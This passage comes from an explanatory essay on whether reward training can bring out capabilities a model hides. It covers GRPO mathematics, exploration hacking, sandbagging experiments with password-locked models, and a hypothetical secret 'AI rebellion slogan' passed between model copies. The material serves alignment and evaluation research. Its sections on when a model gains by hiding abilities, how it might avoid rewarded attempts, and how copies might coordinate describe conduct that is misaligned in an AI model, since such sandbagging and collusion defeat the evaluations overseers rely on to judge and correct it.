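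Evaluators can also ask how much effort it would take to bring out an ability, rather than try to settle whether the model has it. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposes estimating what capabilities a "moderate" amount of elicitation effort might reach, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. The evaluator tries some very basic elicitation, then treats the remaining failures differently according to their type. METR wants some active effort partly because an outside evaluator may suspect that someone has adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while leaving most of the relevant abilities intact. This procedure takes less work than a full attempt on every task, but the result depends on the evaluator's judgement about which failures more work would have fixed.

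### Trouble with the thousand demonstrations

*Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* argues that the performance people can reach by fine-tuning a model on a dataset may depend on how they format the data, and that fine-tuning differs from pre-training in this respect. Its author first made the claim in a post about fine-tuning that failed to bring out GPT-3.5's chess abilities. They present it very tentatively and say they would be surprised if their account had no deep flaws. But if it is even partly right, two teams could each write 1,000 demonstrations of the same task, format them differently, and reach different verdicts on whether the model has the ability. The question of whether "a reasonable dataset" would work therefore doesn't always have one answer. An evaluator could ask whether *some* reasonable format would work, but would then have to search through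 the formats.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises another case where demonstrations may be the wrong test, in which a model does a task best with a strategy people don't use. Suppose a model can find security holes using patterns in code that no person would notice, but does badly when it copies experts' methods. It would fail the test with demonstrations but pass the test about serving its own goals. The proposal applies the second test only to models that might gradient hack, so it would classify this model as incapable even though it could find the holes whenever it had a reason to.

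### What the model would do if it tried

Many people would say that a model can do something if it would succeed when it tried. Another commenter under Carlsmith's post defined "capable" this way. The commenter's example was a misaligned model that keeps quiet about a security hole during testing, because people would patch it, and then exploits it after deployment. The critic asked which of the seven cases would then refute the hypothesis. That is hard to answer because the cases describe what people did and how well the model performed, but not whether it was trying.

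Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, have a more exact definition of capability elicitation, which Carlsmith quotes in a footnote. It means training a model, with a given reward signal, to earn as high an average reward during training as it would if it were trying to do well rather than sabotage the training. Suppose the model would average 0.8 over a training run if it tried. Elicitation has succeeded if the model does average 0.8, but if it averages 0.3, sabotage has lowered its average reward by 0.5.

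This definition doesn't require separating eliciting from teaching, because a willing model would also learn during the run and the 0.8 already includes the effect of that learning. But because the definition is based on reward, it also counts reward that a willing model would earn by reward hacking.

Carlsmith regards Shlegeris and Greenblatt's definition as similar to his own, because a capable model that tried to do well would probably succeed. The definitions differ for a model that doesn't know what it can do. If such a model tried its best to hack a computer but never found the right approach, it would get zero reward. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would count that as complete elicitation, whereas Carlsmith would still say that training had failed to bring out an ability.

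The critic suggested dropping the word "capable" and comparing two levels of performance. The hypothesis would then be that a fully autonomous AI system could not do better at a task than people can get it to do with current techniques. The system may fine-tune itself, but only with about the same resources as people. Once AI systems are better than unaided people at eliciting abilities from other AI systems, people would have to use AI help too for the claim to stay true. The critic considered this an advantage of the definition.

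This definition suits the worry about a model acting against people, because that worry is about what the model could do on its own. It also gives a sensible answer about GPT-4. The methods of 2033 would matter only if GPT-4, left to itself in 2023, could have found something as good. But the comparison is hard to run. It requires giving a possibly dangerous model full autonomy, which the evaluation is supposed to help people avoid, and a model that expected a test could hold back during the comparison too.

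### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, define ability by what prompts can bring out. Their definitions are informal because they know of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if at least one "reasonable" prompt gets the model to exhibit it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

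Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. A model that knows no French could find *chien* in the dictionary and copy out "dog", which would show only that it can look words up.

Many real prompts fall between these two. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 French words and the prompt gives ten other words with their translations. The examples make the task clear, but they don't include the meaning of test words such as *chien*, so if the model gets most of the test words right, it must have known them already. Suppose an expert then adds a guideline that French words ending in *-té* often become English words ending in *-ty*. The guideline partly teaches the task, because it supplies the answers for *liberté* and *société*. But if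 the model also correctly translates *santé* as "health", that answer didn't come from the guideline.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. If the training data contain the 1,000 test words, a good score may show only that the model memorised them. If the data contain 1,000 other words, a good score is strong evidence that the model already knew French, because a model usually can't work out the meaning of one word from the meanings of others.

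An outcome reward provides less information than a dictionary. Suppose a model has to translate French words by choosing from a list of 1,000 English words, and is told only whether each choice is right. If it knew no French, it would need about 500 guesses per word on average, even if it never repeated a mistake. If it gets most of the words right after a few guesses each, the reward can't have taught it the vocabulary.

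With vocabulary, it is unusually easy to tell whether training taught an ability or brought it out, because each word is a separate fact. Multiplication is harder because one method covers every case and fits on a page. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples might multiply numbers it had never seen because it already knew the method or because the examples taught it, and testing it on new numbers wouldn't show which. Evaluators could fine-tune a similar model whose pre-training had left out multiplication and see whether it learned just as quickly, but pre-training another model would be expensive. A thousand demonstrations are far too few to teach a language but may be plenty to teach a short procedure, so a limit of 1,000 rules out teaching more reliably for some abilities than for others.

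How much it matters whether training revealed an ability or created it depends on who might use the ability. Greenblatt and Roger's definition covers abilities that people could get from a model through prompts alone and abilities that a misaligned model could use for itself. They note that it leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that people with access to the weights could exploit. For an evaluator worried about those people, a model that becomes dangerous after 1,000 demonstrations is a concern in either case.

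Anyone testing Carlsmith's hypothesis must be able to tell whether training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues observe that when earlier researchers used a little fine-tuning to undo a model's safety training, it wasn't always clear whether they had brought out hidden capabilities or restored lost ones. Greenblatt and colleagues use password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so they know in advance that the ability is there.

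## How reward for a checked result changes a model, and when it cannot

Even if a model certainly has an ability, as a password-locked model does, and the checker never makes a mistake, people still need a way to turn the checker's results into changes to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning does this using the model's own attempts, so what it can change depends on which attempts the model makes.

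### One round of training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common RL method for training language models on checkable problems. In each round, the software gives the model a problem and samples a group of attempts, say eight. The checker scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

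If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the reward doesn't change the model. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, GRPO "learns only from groups whose attempts disagree".

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with two possible scores, this gives each success an advantage of √(failures ÷ successes). In a group of 64 with one success, the success gets √63, or about 7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the weights, which is useful if the success is real. A wrong result has the same effect if it is the only one the checker accepts.

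Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help when every attempt fails, because the standard deviation is then zero and GRPO by convention sets the advantages to zero too. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update is exactly zero in this case. Only a KL penalty, an optional term that discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself, can still change the weights. The full formula in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also limits how much the training can gain from changing an attempt's probability in one update, but this limit can't create a reward-driven update when every attempt fails.

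### The formula behind it

Researchers call the model's rule for choosing its attempts its policy. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model makes attempt *y* at a given problem, and let *r*(*y*) be the attempt's score. Training tries to raise the average score *J*. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the weights:

∇*J* = average of *r*(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y*), over the model's own attempts.

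The term ∇ log π(*y*) is the change to the weights that most quickly makes attempt *y* more likely. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every score leaves the average update the same but makes estimates from small samples less noisy. GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline.

With scores of 0 and 1, the average score is just the probability of success, *p*. Failures contribute nothing to the formula, so it becomes

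∇*J* = *p* × (average of ∇ log π(*y*) over successful attempts).

If *p* is tiny, the average update is usually tiny too, even if a successful attempt would clearly show the model what to do. The software estimates this average from a sample of attempts because it can't compute it over all possible ones. If none of the sampled attempts succeeded, the estimate is zero.

Expert iteration is a simpler method that has the same difficulty. People sample many attempts, keep the ones that pass, fine-tune the model to imitate them, and repeat with the improved model. The model can learn a lot from each success, but if *p* is the chance that an attempt passes, people need 1/*p* attempts on average to get one. If nothing passes, they have no examples to train on.

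### An illustration with numbers

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a group of 64 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴. This is about 6% when *p* is 0.001. When *p* is one in a million, it is about 0.006%, so only about one group in 15,600 gives the model anything to learn from. Groups with no successes quickly become rarer as *p* rises. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that a group of 16 contains no successes 18.5% of the time when *p* is 0.1, but only 0.33% of the time when *p* is 0.3.

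A very small model shows how long the improvement takes. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and two possible outcomes, success and failure, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected gradient is then *p*(1 − *p*). If the software adds this amount to θ at every step, the number of steps needed to go from a starting probability *p*₀ to 1/2 is approximately

1/*p*₀ − 1/(1 − *p*₀) + 2 ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀).

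When *p*₀ is small, the first term is much larger than the others, so the time grows roughly as 1/*p*₀. Progress is slowest at the start. If *p*₀ is one in a million, the policy spends about half of its million steps getting to two in a million.

If people instead train the model to imitate a successful demonstration, the gradient is 1 − *p*, which is largest when the model almost never succeeds. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*₀.

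| Starting probability of success | Chance that a group of 64 contains a success | Steps to reach 1/2 with reward | Steps to reach 1/2 with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 13 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 108 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 6% | 1,013 | 8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.006% | about 1,000,000 | 15 |

These numbers illustrate the mathematics and don't describe any real model. In a real model, many tasks share the same weights, so training on one task may make success on another more likely. But the last two columns show why Carlsmith's hypothesis about tasks people can already do is much safer than his main one. With groups of 64 and very rare successes, dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update in this small model about eight times larger, but the time still grows as 1/*p*₀.

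Having more than two options can slow training, because the model may shift toward a mediocre option before it finds the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting points for a policy with three options. In both, a poor option has a probability of 94%. When the best option started at 5% and the mediocre one at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the best option at first became less likely, and the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the mediocre one.

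A different update rule can shorten such delays. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) propose weighting each update by how good and how improbable the action was. They prove that, in simple choice problems, a limiting form of this rule escapes a bad starting point in time that grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio. A language model, though, still has to sample a rare success before any rule can give that success more weight.

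Groups with no success are common on hard problems. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, trained small models on about 6,800 difficult mathematics problems. Models trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of such problems, even when a problem counted as solved if at least one of 16 answers was correct. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared versions of models saved during training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and performance. This correlation doesn't show how much harm the failed groups do, since a better model would have fewer of them anyway.

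### Four conditions between a checker and a trained model

For training on a checked result to bring out an ability reliably, four things have to be true:

1. The model has the ability. If it doesn't, training must teach the ability, which may take far more work or be impossible.
2. The model sometimes succeeds during training. Otherwise there is nothing to reward.
3. What the model learns carries over to new cases. A model that memorises the commands for hacking one computer may be unable to hack the next.
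4. The checker accepts only real successes. If it accepts something else, the training may make that more common instead.

Carlsmith's hypothesis is about cases where the model can do the task and people can reliably check the result. The dispute is about the other two conditions, which separate being able to check a result from being able to train a model to produce it. Even when people know exactly what a success looks like, the model may never produce one during training, or it may produce many but learn to succeed only on the training problems.

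How much this gap matters depends on the goal. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can hack a particular computer needs one genuine success. If *p* is 0.001, a few thousand attempts will almost certainly produce one without any training. Someone who wants to use the model routinely to find insecure computers by hacking them needs it to succeed often and on machines it hasn't seen before.

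### Reward that acts on the model itself

Shulman's argument for optimism is that a model can't keep its motives separate from its training the way a person can keep them separate from a job. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him about a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who has to deliver research results to stay employed but can still pass on secrets. Shulman replied that the spy cooperated only where it served his existing motives. He said nobody had wired the spy's nervous system to his supervisors' praise, or re-engineered his brain to do more of whatever he was doing when he accidentally helped the project more, and less of whatever he was doing when he helped it less.

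Gradient descent does something like this to a model by changing the weights that produce the behaviour, including any that make the model reluctant. Shulman thinks this would put rebellious AI systems in a far worse position than any human conspirators. The AI systems would have to keep delivering whatever people can evaluate, including good plans for suppressing an AI rebellion. They would also get a higher rating for revealing identifiable evidence of their own conspiracy.

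Carlsmith finds a version of this argument persuasive. If a model already knows how to do a task, training only has to make it use that knowledge, and a checkable result shows which attempts to reward. This pressure may be hard to resist. For example, if a reluctant model seriously tries to hack a computer 1% of the time, and those attempts work, training can reward them. By the calculation above, the rate of serious attempts would rise from 1% to 50% in about 100 steps.

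But the argument depends on the model *accidentally* helping. Carlsmith's main objection is that if people don't know how to do a task, and the model avoids showing them any part of it, it isn't clear how to train the model to do it. The model might produce unsuccessful hacks indefinitely, even when people try to force it to explore.

A commenter under Carlsmith's post thought the hypothesis was false for reinforcement learning, because a reward can't shape a model whose attempts never come close to earning it. The commenter compared this to avoiding nicotine addiction by never trying nicotine. They also suggested that people who think mainly about gradient descent and people who think mainly about RL have different intuitions for good reason. If you have a correct answer, gradient descent can push the model towards it even if the model would never have produced it, whereas RL usually can't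 reinforce a correct answer until the model produces one.

A language model almost never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a long attempt consists of many choices, and their probabilities multiply. If a hack takes 20 steps and the model has only a 10% chance of choosing a suitable action at each, the whole hack has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. There may be many ways to hack the computer, which would raise the chance of success, but perhaps not enough. One response is to make the model choose more randomly, but Beliaev cites earlier work in which standard ways to encourage exploration didn't solve the problem and could make training unstable.

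Researchers call it "exploration hacking" when a model deliberately avoids the attempts that training would reward. Hubinger's key assumption behind evaluations that rely on RL is that the model isn't doing this. A model may also fail to make those attempts unintentionally, because it doesn't know it can hack the computer.

### Why holding back could be a mistake for the model

After discussing his objection with others, Carlsmith came to see the model's uncertainty about what people can do as a key part of the question. If people can demonstrate a task that the model pretends it can't do, training on the demonstrations might stop it from failing and also change the motives that made it hold back. So a model that wants to keep its motives should hold back only when it is confident that people can't do the task.

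For instance, suppose a model gains 1 from hiding an ability if people can't do the task, and loses 9 if they can and retrain it. If the model assigns a probability *q* to people being able to do this, it gains on average from hiding the ability only if 1 − *q* is greater than 9*q*, which means *q* must be below 10%. Estimating *q* could be difficult, because people may have many AI assistants, and if they can stop those assistants from coordinating, a model won't be able to determine whether another one has already shown them how to do the task.

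Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest using this uncertainty in training by mixing RL tasks with tasks on which the model learns to imitate people who have AI help. The model could then safely hold back only if it were very confident that it was working on an RL task and not one with demonstrations. They would also test whether models can do things that seem easier than interfering with gradient descent, such as predicting how training will affect their own internals. With these precautions, they think people could bring out a model's abilities in most important settings, but not where reward is extremely rare.

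Carlsmith points out that, in the argument about uncertainty, a model is able to hold back but has a reason not to. If people can reliably create enough uncertainty, he would still count his hypothesis as true. But it would be true because the model is uncertain and has difficulty coordinating with other models, not because reward is powerful enough on its own. Exceptions would then be harder to predict, because people would have to work out how the model weighs the risks.

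The deterrent may also be weakest on some of the most useful tasks. If people ask a model in what circumstances it would try to seize power, they probably don't know the answer already, so the threat of a demonstration deters the model less. Carlsmith adds that a deceptive model might act as though they don't know even if it is unsure, because if they do know, its plan has already failed. In the calculation above, being caught would then add little to the model's losses.

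### A phrase that only the model knows

Shlegeris describes a hypothetical case in which a model faces almost no risk. The model has a secret "slogan of the AI rebellion", which it says only when it thinks the time is right for AI systems to cause a catastrophe together. Any copy of the model that sees the slogan passes it on and starts behaving dangerously.

Getting the model to reveal the slogan is a checkable task, because people can train one copy to write innocent-looking messages and reward it when a message causes another copy to do something terrible, presumably in a controlled test. But the model can easily give the slogan such a low probability that it never comes up in training and is never rewarded. The model can also be extremely confident that people don't know the slogan, because nothing they have learned elsewhere would tell them what it is.

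Ruling out wrong slogans would bring the model little closer to the right one. If the slogan is six words from a list of 2,000, there are 6.4 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and a million different failures would rule out about one in every 64 trillion. Punishing the model for each failure would move it away from that slogan, but almost every slogan it could try next would also be wrong.

Shlegeris wasn't sure whether to call this deliberate sandbagging or a hard search problem that the model declines to help with, and he had no idea whether a real model would have such a slogan. The case shows that a checkable result is not always enough, even when the model could produce it in a few words. Hacking is a more favourable case for training because there are usually many possible attacks, attacks share techniques, and people already know how to carry out some of them. A model that hides one particular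 attack also takes a greater risk that someone else will find it.

### Finding successes to reward

The simplest response to groups with no success is to skip them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which detects groups with identical scores and samples again, so that every update uses some information. This saves computation when a model solves some problems and not others, but it doesn't produce a success on a problem the model never solves. The same survey describes a method that gets an update from identical scores by using how uncertain the model was at each point in its answers. Training can then continue, but the checker still hasn't provided any evidence of what a correct answer looks like.

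**Partial credit** lets the software distinguish between failures. In the banana task, reaching an ordinary user account could earn 0.3, and full control of the screen could earn 1. If 64 attempts all left the screen blank but some had reached an account, their rewards would then differ in a useful way. *What Broke & Why* recommends a reward with a range for this reason. But people have to know which intermediate results lead towards success. If the only workable attack doesn't involve a user account, the extra reward will train the model to pursue the wrong approach. Partial credit can also encourage a model to keep collecting it without ever finishing the task.

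Easier versions of the problem can produce complete successes. One example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems in Lean, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network on mathematical text and code, then on about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs, so it could already find some proofs when RL began.

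The team then had a language model translate about one million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and Lean checked the results. Even a bad translation could be useful, because AlphaProof could still succeed by proving or disproving it. AlphaProof also improved on competition problems that the team had kept out of training, so what it learned carried over to new cases.

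For each problem AlphaProof still couldn't solve, the team used software to generate many variants, including simplifications and generalisations, and trained AlphaProof on them with RL. On a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips solved 43.7%. Training on variants raised this to 58.3% but took an average of 500 chip-days per problem. That is 1,000 times as much computing, so the comparison doesn't show how much search alone would have gained with the same computing. An earlier 360-fold increase in search time had added only about 10 percentage points.

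At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that weren't geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Each took two to three days of this extra training. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things. It was also weaker at combinatorics on the past problems, solving 20.3% of them, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. Success varied this much even though Lean checks proofs equally strictly in all three subjects. The results don't show whether AlphaProof lacked the ability to solve the remaining problems or just never found the right attempt.

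AlphaProof also had no apparent reason to hold back. With the banana task, people could set up computers with known security holes, train the model to hack those, and gradually move to more secure ones. This might well help a model that didn't know what it could do. But a model that was deliberately hiding a particular attack could learn to break into all the easy computers and still fail on the one people cared about, if it could tell that computer from the others.

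**Hints** make the original problem temporarily easier. Beliaev gives a model the beginning of a correct solution and asks it to finish. A longer beginning usually means more successes, so the software can adjust the length during training to keep the success rate near 50%. One reason for this target is that an evenly split group of attempts has the most pairs of a success and a failure to compare. With 64 attempts, 32 successes make 1,024 pairs, while one success makes only 63. Beliaev doesn't treat this as proof that 50% is best and supports the choice with experiments.

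Towards the end of training, the software shortens the hints until the model has to solve the problems alone. With the same training compute, excluding some preparation to find suitable hint lengths, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way was more than twice as accurate on unseen problems as one trained with ordinary GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was 1.6 times as accurate. *POPE* (2026) also gives models the beginnings of known solutions, but only to guide their attempts, not as text to imitate.

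Someone must already have a correct solution to give such hints, and nobody has one for the banana task. Experts could offer weaker hints, such as which part of the system looks vulnerable, and AI assistants might offer better ones. These could be enough if the model just hadn't thought to look there.

**Telling the model what earns the reward** takes almost no effort. If a model doesn't realise that a blue banana counts as success, a sentence in the prompt may be enough to get it to try. A commenter under Carlsmith's post suggested that a model that understands its situation and wants reward for its own sake would do almost anything people said would be rewarded. But a model that wants to hide its ability can learn from the same prompt which result to avoid.

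**A few demonstrations** can make a model's first successes much more likely, and RL can then build on them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few good demonstrations often restore an ability that people have deliberately hidden, and that RL is less reliable without them. When people can't do a task, they can demonstrate related ones, such as hacking other computers. But Beliaev cites evidence that training on demonstrations first can make a model's later attempts less varied, which leaves RL with fewer approaches to choose from.

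Most of these remedies require people to know something useful about the task, even if they can't do all of it. They can often break a difficult hack into stages, practise on weaker computers or demonstrate similar attacks. They can do none of this for the rebellion slogan. A phrase with five of the six words right has no effect on the other copy, just like any other wrong phrase, and a demonstration would have to contain the slogan itself.

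## Experiments that hide an ability and try to train it back out

To test whether training can bring out a hidden ability, researchers need models that are known to have one. Ordinary models are hard to use for this because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, there are only a few known natural cases in which a model had an ability that prompts failed to show. People usually discover such a case when a later method works, so the known cases exclude any ability that no method has brought out.

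Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with hidden abilities, called password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless given the password. The experimenters use the password to measure what the model can do, then test how much of that performance they can recover by training, without using the password.

Suppose a model solves 50% of problems with the password and 10% without it. If training raises the 10% to 46%, it has recovered 36 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 90%. In general, the recovery rate is

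(accuracy after training − locked accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy).

This rate can exceed 100%, because fine-tuning may improve the model as well as bring out the hidden ability. The score with the password measures what the model could already do, so a trained model can score higher.

### How to lock a model

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. They fine-tuned each one to give a strong model's answer to a problem if the prompt contained the password, and a weaker model's answer if it didn't. For most tasks, the weaker model was Pythia-1B, which has about one billion parameters.

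The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the examples that called for a weak answer, the team inserted other text, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This taught the model to respond to the password itself rather than to any odd sentence.

The team also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one. Without this step, the weak model often made no meaningful attempt at the task. The team reasoned that people can usually get at least a poor attempt from a real model by showing it poor demonstrations. But this step also made a locked model more likely to sometimes produce a good answer by chance, which matters for the experiments with reward.

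There were four main tasks:

- **Code.** The model writes programs for 3,837 problems, and software compares what the programs print with the correct output.
- **Mathematics.** The model solves problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems with known answers.
- **Code critiques.** The model explains what is wrong with a faulty program. Software accepts the explanation if it is close enough in meaning to a reference explanation.
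- **MMLU.** The model answers 15,439 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law.

The team used separate problems for locking the models, trying to unlock them and the final test, so a model couldn't do well by memorising answers from training.

### What a few demonstrations bring back

With good demonstrations, most of the hidden performance came back very quickly. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, repeated hundreds of times, was often enough. A model can't learn to solve hundreds of different programming problems from one worked program, so it must already have been able to solve most of them.

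(The team chose the number of passes that gave the best average score on the test problems, which probably flatters the results a little. The effect is far too large for this to explain it.)

MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. With four options, a letter carries at most two bits of information, so 500 answers carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, which is shorter than most programs. That is far too little to teach a model law, medicine and physics, so the demonstrations must mainly have brought out knowledge the model already had.

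On code critiques, fine-tuning on the reference explanations left the model well short of its performance with the password. RL on this task had made the strong model better than a model that only imitated the references. When the team instead trained the locked model on the strong model's own critiques, which evaluators wouldn't normally have, it came very close to its performance with the password. This is a small example of the earlier problem that a model may do a task best in a way its demonstrators don't use.

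Experiments on larger models have given similar results. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King fine-tuned eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the missing performance on average, and it worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest.

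In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team locked some models and left others unlocked, and a second team had to tell them apart. Both locked models in the main game came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One of them, Cedar, held back on many tests by closely imitating a weaker model. The many prompts the second team tried didn't reliably bring out Cedar's ability. Fine-tuning on one correct transcript from a Claude model did, and Cedar then performed better than it had with the password.

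The other locked model, Oak, held back only on a set of hacking challenges. The second team ran out of time to train it on those, but a test after the game showed that one demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Much of the gain from the demonstration therefore didn't come from undoing the lock. Some unlocked models in the game also improved after the same kind of training.

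A demonstration can even give the model the answer. One test was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the winning moves from the demonstration. Most of the models scored close to 100% after training, but those scores are almost no evidence of whether they could play before.

All of these demonstrations were correct. Greenblatt and colleagues also used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, probably because it was hard for them to learn all its mistakes. But imitating its answers still taught them to perform below their own ceilings, often far below, however many answers they trained on.

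Greenblatt and colleagues mention that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If the earlier model was much less capable, poor performance after this training would be weaker evidence that Claude 3 lacked the skills.

### How far the unlocking spreads

Evaluators can't write demonstrations for every task, so it would help if training on one task also unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning locked models on one subject at a time. In mathematics, training on one area restored performance in the others as much as training on all of them did. When they locked a single model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations from one also unlocked the other. On MMLU, the results varied by subject but were usually good.

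The team then gave each subject its own password, so a model might need one sentence to show its ability in algebra and another to show its ability in geometry. Fine-tuning on one subject still restored the model's ability in the others, although the separate passwords had hidden the abilities less well to begin with. The team tentatively suggests that a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in general more readily than it singles out right answers in a particular subject, such as biology. Training that favours right answers in one subject would then favour them in every subject.

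Le and colleagues found evidence for something similar inside locked models. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with its activations when it held back, and calculated the direction in which the two differed. A direction they calculated from school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, so it seemed to represent whether the model was holding back rather than what it was hiding.

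Training on one task does not always bring out hidden abilities on others. Cedar, a model that held back on many tests, improved widely after training on most single tasks. For instance, a demonstration on a hard science question improved its hacking by 17%. Another model, Oak, hardly improved on tasks other than the one it was trained on. Training it on general reasoning problems raised its score on those by 7% but did not improve its hacking.

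This is probably because Oak wasn't holding back on reasoning problems. When a model already performs as well as it can on one task, rewarding or demonstrating success there does little to change its behavior on another. In Cedar, training on almost any task countered the same tendency to hold back.

This is a problem for the plan, discussed earlier, of putting a lot of effort into ten randomly chosen abilities and hoping the model will then try its best at everything else. The plan might work on a model like Cedar, but it would work on a model like Oak only if hacking happened to be among the ten.

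In a related test, Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out when they locked the model. The lock spread to that subject anyway, so the model did badly there without the password. The paper's main text describes fine-tuning on demonstrations from the left-out subject as not very effective, but an appendix reports that it needed about as many demonstrations as usual. Either way, leaving the subject out of the locking didn't make the hidden ability easier for evaluators to bring out.

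### Reward without demonstrations

Training on demonstrations tests only the weaker of Carlsmith's two hypotheses. To test something closer to his main one, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models without demonstrations, using only a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

One method was expert iteration. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems once each and then trained to imitate the 64 best attempts. A full run had 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 attempts. If at least 10% of the attempts in a round were correct, the model trained only on correct ones. If fewer were correct, the software filled the remaining places with wrong answers, because it broke ties at random. At 1% correct, the 64 examples would include about six correct answers and 58 wrong ones, and if no attempts were correct, all 64 would be wrong answers chosen at random.

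Another method, iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO), compared two attempts at the same problem. If only one was correct, training made it more likely relative to the other. The software discarded pairs in which both attempts had the same score. If 1% of attempts succeeded, independently of each other, only about 2% of pairs would be useful. As with expert iteration, the improved model then produced the next round's attempts, so a few early successes could lead to many more.

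The results depended heavily on how good the locked model's visible answers were:

- On code and critiques, both methods recovered most of the hidden performance if the weak model was good enough. On code, imitating Pythia-1B was good enough.
- On mathematics, models imitating Pythia-1B did much worse, because they almost never found a good solution to reward.
- Some models had learned to produce text from one fixed random distribution whatever the problem was. RL couldn't bring out their abilities.

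In an additional test, a model with random visible behaviour scored above chance after one round of DPO. The team found this very surprising and suspected it was a side effect of how they had locked the models.

The results on code and critiques are encouraging for Carlsmith's main hypothesis, but those on mathematics and the random models are not. All the locked models had the hidden ability, and their answers could be checked automatically. The reward failed where there were too few successes to reinforce, though easier practice problems or far more attempts might have produced some. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried PPO, a widely used RL method, but had difficulty getting it to work, which shows how easily an attempt can fail for technical reasons.

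For code, GPT-3.5 rated each program on a five-point scale, so that a nearly correct program could get a higher reward than one that was far from correct. This more detailed reward made learning somewhat faster, but performance eventually fell because the programs with the highest ratings weren't always correct.

The team fine-tuned some locked models on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, a somewhat better model than Pythia-1B, before using RL. These models often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than models trained with RL alone, even though their hidden ability was better than the answers they were fine-tuned on.

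Fine-tuning worked best when it stopped before the model's test accuracy peaked. The paper doesn't establish why, but one possible reason is the loss of variety mentioned earlier.

### How deep the lock goes

Fine-tuning created these locks, so it may not be surprising that fine-tuning can remove them. Earlier work found that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes that are easy to undo. An ability a model has hidden since its original training might be much harder to bring out.

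Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task. Very small models, with 18 million parameters, learned to apply simple functions in sequence to four digits. One function might turn 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and the next might turn that into 0 0 7 9. A locked model behaved as though half of the 32 functions did nothing. Some models learned the task first and were then locked by fine-tuning, while others learned the task and the lock together.

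The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small. The experiment makes it less likely that the main results depend entirely on shallow locks, though a small model that manipulates digits differs greatly from a large language model.

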